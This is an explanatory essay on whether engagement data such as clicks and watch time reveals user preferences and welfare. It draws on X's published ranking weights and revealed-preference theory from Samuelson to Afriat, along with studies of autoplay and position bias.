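# Does Engagement Reveal Preference? Clicks, Watch Time and Welfare Economics

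## What is being claimed when engagement is called a revealed preference?

Companies that run online platforms decide what to show people largely by predicting what they will click on, watch and come back for. Many in the industry also treat those actions as evidence of what users want, and even of what is good for them. This reasoning comes from economics, where the idea of revealed preference has been in use since the 1930s. A person's revealed preference is the ranking of options that an observer attributes to them based on what they chose when other options were available. Welfare economics, which studies whether policies and markets leave people better or worse off, has long used such rankings as a guide to welfare, meaning how well a person's life goes for that person. It is much less clear that clicks and viewing hours can support the same reasoning.

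Someone opens a video app at nine in the evening, meaning to watch for twenty minutes, and puts the phone down at twenty past ten. The company has a record of which videos she watched, how long she spent on each, any likes, and when she left, but not of how long she had planned to stay. From this record it can fairly conclude that videos like these, served in this order at this hour, tend to keep her watching, and it can use that to predict what she will do tomorrow evening. It may want to go further and conclude that she wanted the extra hour, or that the hour did her good. She might agree, or she might say that she was too tired to get up.

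### From clicks to a ranked feed

Engagement is recorded behaviour towards content or a product, such as clicks, watch time, session length, likes and return visits. Platforms rely on it partly because a computer needs a numerical target. The newsletter Slow Boring points out that nobody can simply tell a machine to "show Matt some stuff you think he's likely to be interested in". Engineers therefore use engagement as a measurable substitute for interest.

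X, formerly Twitter, publishes code for its "For You" feed, which makes it a convenient example. The documentation that X (2026) issued with the code sets out the steps. The system gathers candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from the rest of the site, and throws out duplicates, old posts and anything from accounts she has blocked. A neural network takes in her recent history of likes, replies and shares. For each remaining post it estimates the probability that she will like it, reply to it, click on it, watch its video or linger over it, and also the probability that she will mute the author or report the post. A formula multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

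score = Σ (weight × P(action))

The system then sorts the posts by score and serves the ones at the top.

In August 2026 X also released the weights, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, though outsiders cannot confirm that the live site runs exactly this code. The blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts about sixty predictions for every post in the release. A few thousand candidate posts enter the system, 50 remain after scoring and 35 are shown. A predicted like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the post's link 20, each expected second of viewing 0.004, and a report −234.

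Two posts illustrate the arithmetic. Post A is a gardening tip and post B insults the user's football team. She follows both accounts. The weights below are X's from August. The predictions are invented, and only five of the sixty are shown.

| Predicted action | Weight | Post A: prediction | Post A: points | Post B: prediction | Post B: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.050 | 4% | 0.020 |
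| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.050 | 5% | 0.250 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 0.2% | 0.040 | 0.1% | 0.020 |
| Seconds of viewing | 0.004 | 20 | 0.080 | 30 | 0.120 |
| Report | −234 | 0% | 0 | 0.02% | −0.047 |
| Total | | | 0.220 | | 0.363 |

The insult ranks above the gardening tip, even though she is less likely to like it and more likely to report it. Further rules then adjust the scores, for instance by cutting the scores of posts from accounts she does not follow to 75 per cent of their original value.

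Copying a link has forty times the weight of a like partly because people do it so rarely. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that a rare action needs a large multiplier before its tiny probability can affect the total. The weights therefore shouldn't be read as measures of how much people want each thing.

Companies usually judge a change to the weights with an A/B test. They give one randomly chosen group of users the new version and another the old one, then keep whichever version raises the total they care about. Facebook tested ranking itself this way. The journalist Will Oremus, quoted in Birchtree's *Revealed preference for donuts*, described a 2014 internal Facebook report titled "Feed ranking is good". Users who could switch the ranking off spent less time in their feeds, posted less and eventually logged in less often. Those results support the title only if more use is better. Someone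 who doubted that could point out that people given an extra option chose to use Facebook less.

Companies do not treat every kind of engagement as a sign of wanting. X gives blocks, mutes and reports negative weights because, it says, they mark content "the user would likely dislike". It also revises how it treats particular signals. Nikita Bier, formerly X's head of product, conceded in August 2026 that "angry replies were causing people to see more of that content", in a post that 404 Media quoted. X had responded by giving predicted replies extra weight only on friends' posts. The analyst Peter Mick reported in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that by December the weight on a like had risen to 0.708 and the penalty for a predicted tap on "not interested" had gone from −43.2 to −55.72. So the engagement that is said to reveal preference is a weighted total, and the weights already contain the engineers'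 guesses about what each behaviour means.

### Three inferences

A company could rank posts by predicted engagement without any theory of what people want, simply because engagement sells advertising. The claim that engagement is a revealed preference, and therefore shows what is good for people, is an interpretation of the data that requires three inferences: from recorded behaviour to choice, from choice to preference, and from preference to welfare.

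Recorded behaviour is not always a choice. Suppose a log records a video playing for nine minutes. To call that a choice, the company must assume that the viewer had a menu, the set of options open to her at that moment, and picked the video from it. If she had left the room while her phone kept playing, she was not choosing to watch. Even when she is watching, it can be unclear whether she chose the video, because autoplay starts the next one without any interaction from the viewer, as the business analyst Ben Thompson observes in his newsletter Stratechery.

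Even if she did choose to watch another video, saying that she *prefers* it to going to bed is a further claim, because a preference is a ranking that should also show up on other evenings. Economists draw this inference only when a person's choices satisfy consistency axioms, the conditions under which a single ranking can explain those choices. A viewer who sets a twenty-minute limit every morning and overrides it every night makes choices that imply opposite rankings.

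Even a settled preference can be a poor guide to welfare. A viewer might prefer a series of health videos to anything else she could be doing, hold that preference for months, and be worse off because the advice in them is wrong. Companies seldom spell out the reasoning that links engagement to welfare, but Sgarro and Ramachandran (2025), in *It's Time to Rethink the Assumptions That Guide the Design*, trace much the same reasoning in YouTube's pursuit of watch time.

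What a preference implies about welfare depends on what welfare is, and philosophers have three main answers. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that its experiences are pleasant rather than unpleasant. For them the extra hour was good for the viewer if it felt better than what she would otherwise have done, counting the next morning's tiredness. Preference-satisfaction theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she prefers. This account is the closest to economics, and it makes the inference from preference to welfare look almost automatic. But many of its defenders count only the preferences she would have if she were well informed and thinking clearly, which may differ from the ones she acts on. Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge, friendship and health, are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys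 them, so the value of the hour depends on what it gave her and what it displaced.

### Who makes the claim

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, stated the claim plainly in 2025. "People use stuff that's valuable for them," he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had asked how to make sure that people's relationships with AI companions stay healthy.

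Zuckerberg said something similar under oath in February 2026, in a Los Angeles trial over whether social media companies had designed their products to hook young people. The plaintiff's lawyer showed jurors internal milestones in which daily Instagram use rose from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 in 2026. Zuckerberg answered that time spent was a "proxy" for whether users find the platform valuable, Daily Journal reported. He also said he had stopped setting his teams goals for time spent. In a deposition for a separate case in New Mexico, covered by Fortune (2026), he acknowledged that time spent had once been "one of the major engagement goals" and said the move to other metrics came around 2017. A defendant in an addiction trial has an obvious motive to describe time spent as a measure of value, but Zuckerberg had told Patel much the same outside court.

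Zuckerberg's fullest statement of the principle in court, reported in California Insider's *Meta Chief Zuckerberg Testifies in High-Stakes Social Media Addiction Trial*, was that "if something is valuable, people will do it more." It is plausible that value leads to more use, but a company looking at its own data needs to infer value from use. That inference is safe only if little besides value makes people use a product more. Habit, boredom and autoplay can also increase use, and how much of the total they account for has to be measured.

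Thompson uses the economists' vocabulary. When Facebook introduced its News Feed, users protested, some of them outside the company's offices, and Zuckerberg apologised but kept the feed. Thompson, writing in 2022, describes a gap between a stated preference for no News Feed and a revealed preference, "which was that they liked News Feed quite a bit". He thinks the next fifteen years proved the company right. He may be right, but users were never offered Facebook without a News Feed. By staying, they showed that they preferred Facebook with the feed to leaving Facebook, which doesn't establish that they preferred having the feed.

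The same essay contains an odder version of the idea, from the former Facebook executive Sam Lessin. He had seen a man complain that Facebook was recommending a crass video to him. Lessin thinks the man would love the video but would feel bad about himself for clicking on it. In Lessin's account, TikTok solves this problem by playing such videos without being asked, and so shows people what they "actually want to see". On this view, the click is misleading, although it is the closest thing to a deliberate choice in the engagement data, and people reveal their preferences when they don't have to decide anything. Lessin and Thompson agree that what people do is better evidence of their preferences than what they say, but they would have trouble agreeing on which behaviour to use.

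Most people who build on the assumption that engagement reveals preference never state it. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) find it throughout the user models that platforms use to rank content and interpret A/B tests. They write, "To understand what users want, platforms look at what users do."

### The case for it

There are good reasons to look at what users do, partly because behaviour is plentiful. A platform records thousands of actions from a regular user in the time she would take to fill in one questionnaire, and it records them for everyone, including people who ignore questionnaires. Ziv Epstein, a researcher on social media feeds interviewed in Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), rejects equating engagement with values, but he too says platforms use engagement because it is easy to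 measure.

Behaviour also involves giving something up. Watching a documentary uses an evening you could have spent on something else, while telling a pollster that you love documentaries requires no such sacrifice. This is the main reason economists have tended to trust choices over words, and it makes engagement hard for the viewer herself to fake. Other people can still manufacture it by writing posts that fish for replies. Mick found that X's code now includes labels for such posts, with instructions to leave predicted replies out of their scores. The sacrifice can also be very small, and spending three more seconds on a post is weak evidence of a want.

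Kleinberg and colleagues show the conditions under which the inference from engagement to welfare is valid. In the simplest version of their model, a user gets an average value *v* from each item and could get *W* by spending the same time elsewhere. After each item she still wants more with probability *q*, and she leaves as soon as she does not. Her average session then lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items, and her average net benefit is (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*). If *q* rises from 0.90 to 0.95, the average session goes from 10 items to 20 and the benefit doubles. She visits only if *v* is at least *W*, so a longer session never means a loss. A platform that lengthened sessions by raising *q* would make its users better off. These results assume that she makes every decision to continue deliberately, with her own interests in view.

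Probably the biggest reason the claim is attractive is the worry about paternalism. If the company does not defer to what people do, somebody there will have to decide what is good for them, and it is hard to see what would qualify a product manager to do that. Zuckerberg told Patel that when you think someone's activity is bad and they think it is really valuable, most of the time "they're right and you're wrong". That is a good rule of thumb, supported by the history of adults disapproving of novels, comics and television. But he is defending deference to people's own judgement, which engagement data does not record. Patel, who called himself "pretty libertarian" on the subject, was not sure that TikTok users would say they were happy with the time they spend there. If the viewer who stopped at twenty past ten says that she wasted an hour, a company that overrules her because she kept watching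 is also claiming to know better than she does.

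## What did Samuelson's theory prove, and what does it need from the data?

Revealed preference began as an attempt to remove psychology from economics. The economists who founded modern demand theory in the 1870s explained purchases by utility, by which they meant an amount of pleasure, and nobody could observe it. Hands recounts in *The Road to Rationalization* that theorists in the 1930s and 1940s turned to ordinal utility, which ranks options as better or worse without measuring pleasure.

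In a 1938 article, Paul Samuelson, then a graduate student at Harvard, complained that even the most modern theory still showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept". Economists had admitted that introspection could not tell them how utility behaves, but they still made assumptions about the rates at which people would swap one good for another, which introspection cannot settle either. Samuelson proposed to start from what people buy and at what prices.

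The older theory was also circular. In his Nobel lecture, *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics*, Samuelson (1970) recalled economists who insisted that people maximise their utility. Asked what utility was, they could only reply that people would not have acted as they did unless it maximised their satisfaction. He summarised this as "people do what they do". Anyone who says that a viewer must have wanted a video because she watched it is making the same circular argument.

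Samuelson's solution was to ask what a person who maximises utility would never do. He said the idea came to him while he was arguing with one of his teachers about indifference curves, the lines on a graph that join bundles of goods a person ranks equally. He saw that two observations of prices and purchases could be enough to refute the claim that someone maximises utility.

By 1948 Samuelson had become more ambitious, hoping to recover people's preferences from their purchases as well as to do without utility. He wrote that the "individual guinea-pig" reveals his preference pattern through his behaviour in the market, "if there is such a consistent pattern". The Oxford economist Ian Little had shown that, for two goods, an economist can draw a person's indifference curve from enough well-chosen observations of prices and purchases, and Samuelson offered his own proof.

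Historians disagree about whether Samuelson changed his mind. Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, argues that he had settled on ordinal utility by about the middle of 1938 and was never as opposed to utility as many believe. Whatever he believed, the two projects give "preference" different meanings. If "she prefers A to B" is only shorthand for "she picks A over B", then engagement reveals preference by definition, at least where it is a choice, and a company that says so has learned nothing new about her. If a preference is a ranking she holds and expresses through her choices, the claim that engagement reveals it is informative and could be false. Executives who talk about what users want need this second meaning.

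### Two shopping trips

Samuelson's condition is now called the weak axiom of revealed preference. If a person buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another, she must never buy the second when she could have afforded the first.

In symbols, let x₁ be the bundle she buys at prices p₁, and x₂ the bundle she buys at prices p₂. The expression p₁·x₂ is what the second bundle would have cost at the first prices: multiply each quantity by its price and add up. For any two different bundles, the weak axiom requires that

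if p₁·x₂ ≤ p₁·x₁, then p₂·x₁ > p₂·x₂

When the "if" part holds, economists say that x₁ is revealed preferred to x₂, because she chose x₁ when she could have bought x₂ for the same money or less.

Suppose a shopper buys only bread and cheese. On Monday a loaf costs £1 and a cheese £2, and she buys one loaf and four cheeses. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and she buys four loaves and one cheese.

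| Day | Price of a loaf | Price of a cheese | Cost of 1 loaf, 4 cheeses | Cost of 4 loaves, 1 cheese | What she buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | £1 | £2 | £9 | £6 | 1 loaf, 4 cheeses |
| Tuesday | £2 | £1 | £6 | £9 | 4 loaves, 1 cheese |

Each day she spends £9 on one bundle when she could have bought the other day's bundle for £6, so each bundle is revealed preferred to the other. On Monday she could also have bought seven loaves and one cheese for £9. If she likes having more, she must rank that above four loaves and one cheese, so her Monday purchase implies that she strictly prefers the cheese-heavy bundle to four loaves and one cheese. By the same reasoning, her Tuesday purchase implies the opposite, so no single ranking fits both purchases.

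If she swaps the purchases, she buys mostly the cheaper good each day. On Monday she buys four loaves and one cheese for £6, when the other bundle would have cost £9. On Tuesday she buys one loaf and four cheeses for £6, and the other bundle would have cost £9. If her budget each day is what she spent, she could not have afforded the other bundle on either day. Her purchases are now consistent, but they don't show which bundle she likes better.

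The weak axiom also doesn't explain why the first shopper contradicts herself. She bought mostly whatever was more expensive, so perhaps she takes a high price as a sign of quality. Her tastes may also have changed overnight, or she may have misread a label.

### Longer cycles

With only two goods the weak axiom is all an economist needs. With three or more, a person can be consistent in every pair of choices and still go round in a circle. Imagine someone who buys one packet of a hot drink each week:

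| Week | Tea | Coffee | Cocoa | Buys | Could have afforded | Could not have afforded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £2 | £1 | £3 | Tea | Coffee | Cocoa |
| 2 | £3 | £2 | £1 | Coffee | Cocoa | Tea |
| 3 | £1 | £3 | £2 | Cocoa | Tea | Coffee |

Any two of these weeks satisfy the weak axiom. All three together put tea above coffee, coffee above cocoa and cocoa above tea.

Samuelson suspected that ruling out such circles, however long, would make his theory equivalent to the theory of utility. He could not prove it, even with help from leading mathematicians, and left the conjecture out of the published article. Hendrik Houthakker proved it in 1950. Under Houthakker's condition, the strong axiom, if x₁ is revealed preferred to x₂, x₂ to x₃, and so on down to xₙ, and all the bundles are different, then xₙ must not be revealed preferred to x₁.

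The strong axiom is too strict about ties. Suppose tea and coffee both cost £1 a packet, and someone buys two packets of tea one week and two of coffee the next. Each purchase is revealed preferred to the other, so she violates the axiom, although she may simply not mind which she drinks. The generalised axiom makes room for her by separating two cases. Write x₁ R x₂ if the second bundle would have cost *no more* than the first at the prices she faced, and x₁ P x₂ if it would have cost *strictly less*. She satisfies the generalised axiom if her purchases never contain a chain of the form

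x₁ R x₂ R … R xₙ, together with xₙ P x₁

The tea and coffee purchases pass, because neither was strictly cheaper. The bread and cheese purchases fail, because £6 is less than £9.

### What Afriat proved

Economists see only a finite list of a person's purchases, never her whole demand. In *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data* (1964, journal version 1967), Sydney Afriat worked out what such a list can establish, and Hal Varian gave the result its familiar form in 1982. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) states the theorem that a finite record of prices and purchases satisfies the generalised axiom if and only if some well-behaved utility function explains it. A function explains the record if every bundle the person bought has at least as much utility as anything else she could have afforded. It is well-behaved if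 it has no jumps, assigns higher utility to more of any good, and is concave, which roughly means that extra units add less and less utility.

One half of this is easy. If a utility function explains the purchases, a chain that violated the axiom would give x₁ more utility than itself. The other half is the surprising one, since it rules out any further hidden requirement: a record with no such chain always has a utility function to go with it. The proof works by finding two numbers for each purchase t, a utility level uₜ and a positive number λₜ, which stands for how much utility an extra pound would have brought. For every pair of purchases s and t they must satisfy

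uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ(pₜ·xₛ − pₜ·xₜ)

In the failing example, the rejected bundle is £3 cheaper each day. Monday's purchase therefore requires u₂ ≤ u₁ − 3λ₁, and Tuesday's requires u₁ ≤ u₂ − 3λ₂. Adding these inequalities gives 0 ≤ −3λ₁ − 3λ₂, which no positive λ₁ and λ₂ can satisfy.

With the purchases swapped, the minus signs become plus signs and solutions are easy to find. One solution gives a utility function equal to the smaller of loaves + 2 × cheeses and 2 × loaves + cheeses. Both of the shopper's bundles then score 6, the most she could have reached with £6 on either day.

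But other functions explain exactly the same purchases. Adding 2 to the second expression, for example, gives one that scores the cheese-heavy bundle 8 and the bread-heavy one 6. Afriat's theorem guarantees that at least one utility function fits, but usually many do, and some of them differ in how they rank options the person never had to choose between. Chambers and Echenique (2025) allow for this in *Empirical welfare economics*. They use past choices to test whether a distribution of goods could be Pareto optimal, meaning that nobody could gain without someone else losing, under *some* utilities that fit those choices. Their test uses an incomplete ranking, which leaves some pairs of options uncompared.

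A single inconsistent choice can violate the generalised axiom, which seems harsh. Afriat proposed a gentler measure in 1973. The economist counts a rejected bundle as a real alternative only if it cost less than some fraction of what the person spent, and lowers that fraction until the contradictions disappear. In the bread and cheese example, the fraction has to fall to two thirds. This means allowing that the shopper might waste a third of her money, which is a lot to attribute to carelessness.

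### What the record has to contain

The theorems start from a correct table of prices and quantities. To apply them to a real record of behaviour, an analyst has to know or assume a good deal about how the person came to do what she did.

The analyst has to know which options the shopper had. If the shop had only one cheese left on Tuesday, she could not have bought four, whatever the price list said, and her two purchases no longer conflict. The analyst can also infer a preference where there was none, if he wrongly believes she turned down something that was never available.

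Prices matter because they show what else she could have afforded. If bread had really cost £1 and cheese £3 on Tuesday, her four loaves and one cheese would have come to £7 and the other bundle to £13, again with no conflict. Prices also have to change. If a loaf always costs £1 and a cheese always costs £2, "revealed preferred" means only "cost at least as much". No series of purchases can then violate the generalised axiom, so a perfect score is worthless as evidence.

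Missing data on some goods is also a problem. Varian showed in 1988 that an economist who observes only some of the things a person buys cannot refute the hypothesis that she maximises utility. Her purchases of bread and cheese might look inconsistent only because her wine purchases are missing. The economist can still test the hypothesis if the prices of the unrecorded goods, and the person's spending on them, stay constant, as they more or less do during a short laboratory experiment.

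Many choices have no prices, so economists work directly with menus of available options. The basic requirement is then that someone who picks A when B is available should pick B only when A is not. Nishimura, Ok and Quah (2014) point out that theorists who work this way usually assume they can see *every* option a person would be willing to choose from a menu, whereas economists who study purchases in Afriat's tradition assume they see only one. The difference matters when a person likes two options equally. Someone who takes coffee when tea is also available may have been just as happy with tea, and we can't tell from one observation.

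Even if the menu is known, the person choosing has to understand what is on it. The economist Douglas Bernheim imagines a woman called Norma choosing between two closed boxes, a red one that contains apples and a yellow one that contains pears. She misremembers the yellow box as containing bananas. She likes bananas more than apples and apples more than pears, so she takes the yellow box. If she makes the same mistake every day, her choices will satisfy every axiom above, and an analyst who knows what is in the boxes will conclude that she prefers pears to apples. Hausman (2011), in *Revealed-Preference Theory*, draws the general lesson that preferences determine choices only in combination with beliefs. An analyst therefore needs to know people's beliefs to infer their preferences from their choices.

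It is harder to tell from the data whether the consumer deliberately chose what she bought, because purchases made by a fixed rule can be just as consistent as those of a careful chooser. A computer program that always spends half its budget on bread and half on cheese buys exactly what a person would buy if her utility were the number of loaves multiplied by the number of cheeses, so its purchases satisfy the generalised axiom at any prices. Samuelson knew that behaviour can fit a maximising explanation without any deliberate choice. He said that a physicist can describe a falling apple as if it were minimising something, but nobody will credit the apple with freedom of choice.

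Finally, her tastes have to stay the same from one observation to the next, because Afriat's theorem uses one utility function for the whole record. If the analyst allowed her a new one for each observation, he could explain any purchases, including the bread and cheese. A longer record gives more chances to find an inconsistency, but her tastes are also more likely to have changed over a longer period.

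### The premises that bring in welfare

The theorems don't show whether the shopper is better off with her bread or her cheese. The utility function in Afriat's theorem summarizes her purchases. The half-and-half program also has a utility function, though no purchase is good or bad for the program. Samuelson cared about welfare, and in his Nobel lecture he defended the importance of "giving people what they want". But the claim that people are better off when they get what they want needs support from outside the theorems.

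Bernheim stated in 2016 what standard welfare economics adds. It has three premises:

1. Each person is the best judge of her own well-being.
2. Coherent, stable preferences govern those judgements.
3. Those preferences guide her choices, because when she chooses she is trying to benefit herself.

He illustrates their use with Norma again. A new policy will lead her to eat a salad instead of a sandwich, and someone wants to know whether that is good for her. People could argue about this for a long time, but an economist who accepts the premises only has to find out which she would choose. If she would choose the salad, she is better off with it.

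That is very convenient, which helps explain why economists, and later technology companies, found it attractive. But purchase data bears on only one of the premises, that the shopper has coherent, stable preferences. Violating the generalised axiom gives some reason to doubt that she does, while satisfying it gives only limited support, since the program satisfies it too. Prices and quantities cannot show that she judges her own good correctly, or that she was trying to benefit herself when she bought the cheese, so an analyst has to assume both, however many receipts he collects.

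Bernheim gives two reasons for deferring to the individual. It is her life, so her view of it should take priority. Her experience is also private, so she knows how she feels and others can only guess. This gives her a strong advantage in judging how she felt last night, but less of one in predicting how she will feel next month.

The premises also leave open which theory of welfare is right, though an objective-list theorist will object to the first. Bernheim thinks economists need not wait for philosophers to settle this if the economists' notion of welfare captures important aspects of well-being and they can use it.

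He himself finds the premise of coherent, stable preferences untenable and works with a revised set of premises. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen had long before attacked the assumption that people choose only to benefit themselves.

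## Do clicks and watch time count as choices in that sense?

A platform's log contains far more entries than a shopper's receipts, but it is a worse record of what else the person could have chosen and whether she made a choice at all.

### What she could have picked

The University of Chicago puts Netflix's catalogue at more than five thousand titles, and each subscriber sees a small, curated portion of them. Suppose Netflix offers someone three cookery competitions and a film she has already seen, and she watches one of the competitions. Her choice is evidence that she ranks it above the other three offers, but not evidence about the thousands of titles Netflix didn't show her.

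The company chose the posts in a user's feed, so it knows what it offered her, but not what she noticed. A post three screens down is an option in the company's records, but it wasn't an option for her if she stopped scrolling after two. An analyst who counts that post as rejected is assuming a comparison she never made. The log also omits whatever she could have been doing away from the app, a gap like the shopper's missing wine purchases.

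Changing the menu can change how long people stay, even when nothing else changes. In a user study on *WatchLens* (2026), a platform for running recommendation experiments, the researchers kept the home feed, the pool of videos and the interface the same. They varied only the rule for recommending further videos on the page where a video plays. The rule appeared to affect both how long people watched a video and whether they went on to another. There is nothing irrational about that, since people with better options nearby will take them. But it means that session length reflects the company's selection as well as the viewer's tastes. (Amartya Sen's objection, that the menu can alter what a person has reason to choose, is a separate difficulty.)

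Items near the top of a list also get extra clicks because of their position. *A Study of Position Bias in Digital Library Recommender Systems* (2018) measured this effect in Sowiport, a digital library, and JabRef, a program for managing references. The researchers randomly shuffled lists of up to six recommendations, so the best one was no more likely to come first than last. If readers had clicked purely on merit, each position would have received about the same share of clicks. The top position received 53 per cent more than an equal share in Sowiport and 87 per cent more in JabRef. Two readers with identical tastes could therefore leave clicks that imply opposite rankings if they saw the same items in opposite orders.

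Engineers try to correct for this. *Measurement and applications of position bias in a marketplace search engine* (2022) describes a company that randomised some of its rankings to estimate how much a higher place was worth. The company then gave the professionals who advertise on its site a tool for forecasting how many more customers would contact them if they moved up. A correction like this removes an average effect, but the advantage differs between items. Greminger, in *Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives*, finds that cheaper products, and those that offer buyers more, gain more demand from a high rank, so an analyst can't just subtract the same bonus from every top-ranked item.

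### Clicking and carrying on

Like Norma with her closed boxes, someone who clicks on a headline is choosing what she expects the article to contain, so a count of clicks doesn't distinguish a good article from a misleading headline. Watch time helps somewhat, because a viewer who leaves after four seconds probably did not get what she expected. But it doesn't show what a viewer liked about a video she finished. Cruz, Kleinberg and Abebe (2026) point out in *Text as the Richest Preference Signal* that people form preferences over the features of items, and a view does not show which feature mattered.

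Watch time poses its own problem because autoplay can add to it without any action by the viewer, whereas a shopper has to act to buy something. Netflix turns autoplay on by default. As the credits approach, a button for the next episode appears, and the episode starts after five seconds of inactivity. With autoplay off, the viewer has to press the button.

*An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) tested how much this matters. The researchers recruited 76 regular Netflix users in the United States who had never turned autoplay off, and had a random half turn it off for 10 to 17 days. They then compared everyone's official viewing records with the previous six months. Turning autoplay off cut viewing by 21 minutes a day and the average session by almost 18 minutes, relative to the group that kept it. Before the study, participants had averaged about 50 minutes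 a day and 56 minutes a session. Both groups watched more during the study than before it, perhaps because they knew researchers were interested in their viewing, so the 21 minutes is how much less daily viewing rose in the group that turned autoplay off.

The catalogue and the subscription price were the same for both groups. If watch time measured how people rank another episode against stopping, a button press shouldn't make this much difference. The small effort of pressing a button may sway people who hardly care either way. If so, viewers barely wanted the extra minutes, and a company shouldn't count them as equal to the rest.

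Leaving autoplay on was not much of a choice either. All the participants had it on before the experiment, but 62 per cent disagreed with a statement in favour of it. Some may not have known they could turn it off, since the option appears only in the browser version. Yet 95 per cent said they felt in control of how long they spent on Netflix. One participant put on a show for their dog, and several used Netflix to fall asleep.

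In UChicago News' *UChicago scientists study the hidden cost of Netflix's autoplay*, lead author Brennan Schaffner says five seconds is "hardly enough time for viewers to consider" what to do next. The video company Dailymotion made a similar distinction when it tested a system for matching videos to news articles. The analysis in *Every Article Deserves a Video* (2026) covers only pages where visitors had to start the video themselves, in order to "isolate qualified user intent". Visitors who got matched videos watched 19 per cent more than those who got videos at random.

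Tastes may change, partly because of what the platform has recommended. A viewer who has seen cookery competitions at the top of her screen since January may like them by June. An analyst who pools data from the two months may mistake her change in taste for inconsistency. If he looks only at June, he will find a settled preference that the platform helped create, and some systems could profit from creating such preferences.

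### When every minute costs a minute

Suppose an analyst assumes that the viewer knows every option, pays attention and chooses deliberately. He wants to test whether her viewing satisfies the generalised axiom. Most feeds are free, so he uses time as the price.

Let xₜ list the minutes she gives to each video on evening t. A minute of any video costs one minute, so every price is 1, and the evening's total cost is its length, Mₜ. Within that time she could have watched any other mix that lasted no longer. Therefore

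xₛ R xₜ exactly when Mₛ ≥ Mₜ

xₛ P xₜ exactly when Mₛ > Mₜ

In minutes, a chain of evenings that violated the axiom would need

M₁ ≥ M₂ ≥ … ≥ Mₙ > M₁

which would make M₁ greater than itself. No viewing log can violate the axiom on these terms. The budget sets are nested: whatever fits into a short evening also fits into a long one. She could watch nothing but gardening on Monday and nothing but football on Tuesday, then choose by coin toss on Wednesday, and she would pass. So would the dog.

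Afriat's theorem implies that some utility function explains such a log, and total minutes watched is one. If she watches for 80 minutes, she reaches the highest total possible in 80 minutes, whatever she watches. Every log is therefore consistent with the theory that she wants time on the app and doesn't care what is on it. This means that no log can disprove an executive's belief that more viewing is always better.

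The strong axiom can fail here, but only when two evenings of equal length contain different videos. Adding the rest of her life to the record, including sleep, work and dinner, doesn't help, because every day then totals exactly 24 hours and no day is ever shorter than another.

The test can detect inconsistent choices only if the time one kind of clip takes changes relative to another. Suppose an app shows one-minute clips. In the first week, each comedy clip comes with a one-minute advert and science clips have none. In the second week, the adverts move to the science clips. A viewer watches four comedy clips and one science clip in the first week, which takes nine minutes, when one comedy clip and four science clips would have taken six. In the second week she watches one comedy clip and four science clips, which also takes nine minutes, when her first week's mix would have taken six.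 This is the same contradiction as in the bread and cheese example, and a viewing log can record it because the adverts moved.

Economists measure a test's power by how often someone choosing at random would fail it. When every minute watched has a price of one minute, a random chooser never fails. Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh (2013), in *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests*, note that tests on yearly household spending can also be weak, because incomes grow while relative prices stay fairly stable. Laboratory experimenters avoid this by making budgets cross. In a 1997 experiment by Sippel, which the same paper describes, people chose among eight goods under ten different budgets, and 57 per cent violated the axiom, though few did so severely. Without a benchmark, a pass is hard to interpret, since it may be a triumph for the theory or a warning that "almost anything goes", as Beatty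 and Crawford (2011) write in *How Demanding Is the Revealed Preference Approach to Demand?*

An hour at home costs a worker the wage she could have earned, so the price of time can vary with wages. Famulari (2006) tested the generalised axiom on working hours and household purchases in American survey data from 1982 to 1985, and "resoundingly" rejected it. She compared demographically similar households, so some of the contradictions may be differences in taste between families, but it was at least possible for the choices to fail the test.

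An experimenter can also change the menu. The economist Guy Aridor shut off Instagram or YouTube on participants' phones and tracked where their time went instead. If the blocked app was someone's first choice, this reveals her second. To check for consistency, an experimenter would need to remove different apps in turn and see whether one ranking explained all the results. Even consistent results might not carry over to other choices. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) found that supermarket customers' consistency scores were only weakly correlated across types of food and across years.

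### Tests on real platform data

A few researchers have run revealed-preference tests on records of online behaviour. Aprem and Krishnamurthy (2016), in *Utility Change Point Detection in Online Social Media*, tested data on 7,605 popular YouTube videos over 15 periods of about a month. They treated each video as a good and its views as the quantity bought. They set its price at 1 divided by its number of subscribers, on the grounds that videos with more subscribers get more views. They compressed the data into about half as many dimensions to reduce computing time. They report that the generalised axiom held "with probability 0.9", which matches the reliability they had chosen for the compression.

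This price varies, so the test avoids the problem of nested budgets, but no viewer faces it. If a channel doubles its subscribers, the calculated price of its videos halves, although watching them takes a viewer as many minutes as before. The quantities also pool the views of everyone on YouTube, so the "consumer" who passed the test is all of those viewers combined rather than one person.

Passing the test is even less informative when there are many videos to choose from. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, calculate what share of all possible choices satisfies the generalised axiom. In their illustration with two budgets, the share is about 82 per cent for two goods and 95 per cent for three. They prove that the share approaches 100 per cent exponentially fast as goods are added, provided that the number of observations is fixed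 and relative prices keep varying within limits.

The reason is that any contradictory cycle of choices must include at least one point where the person could have afforded a bundle she rejected, even though goods were on average more expensive then than when she later bought it. That can happen only if the bundle leans heavily towards goods that were cheap at that point. This is common with two goods. With thousands, spending spread at random almost never leans far enough, just as thousands of coin tosses almost never produce a share of heads far from half. YouTube views are not spread at random, since a few hits attract most of them, so the theorem doesn't prove that this test was powerless. But with 15 observations and 7,605 goods, passing the test is only weak evidence.

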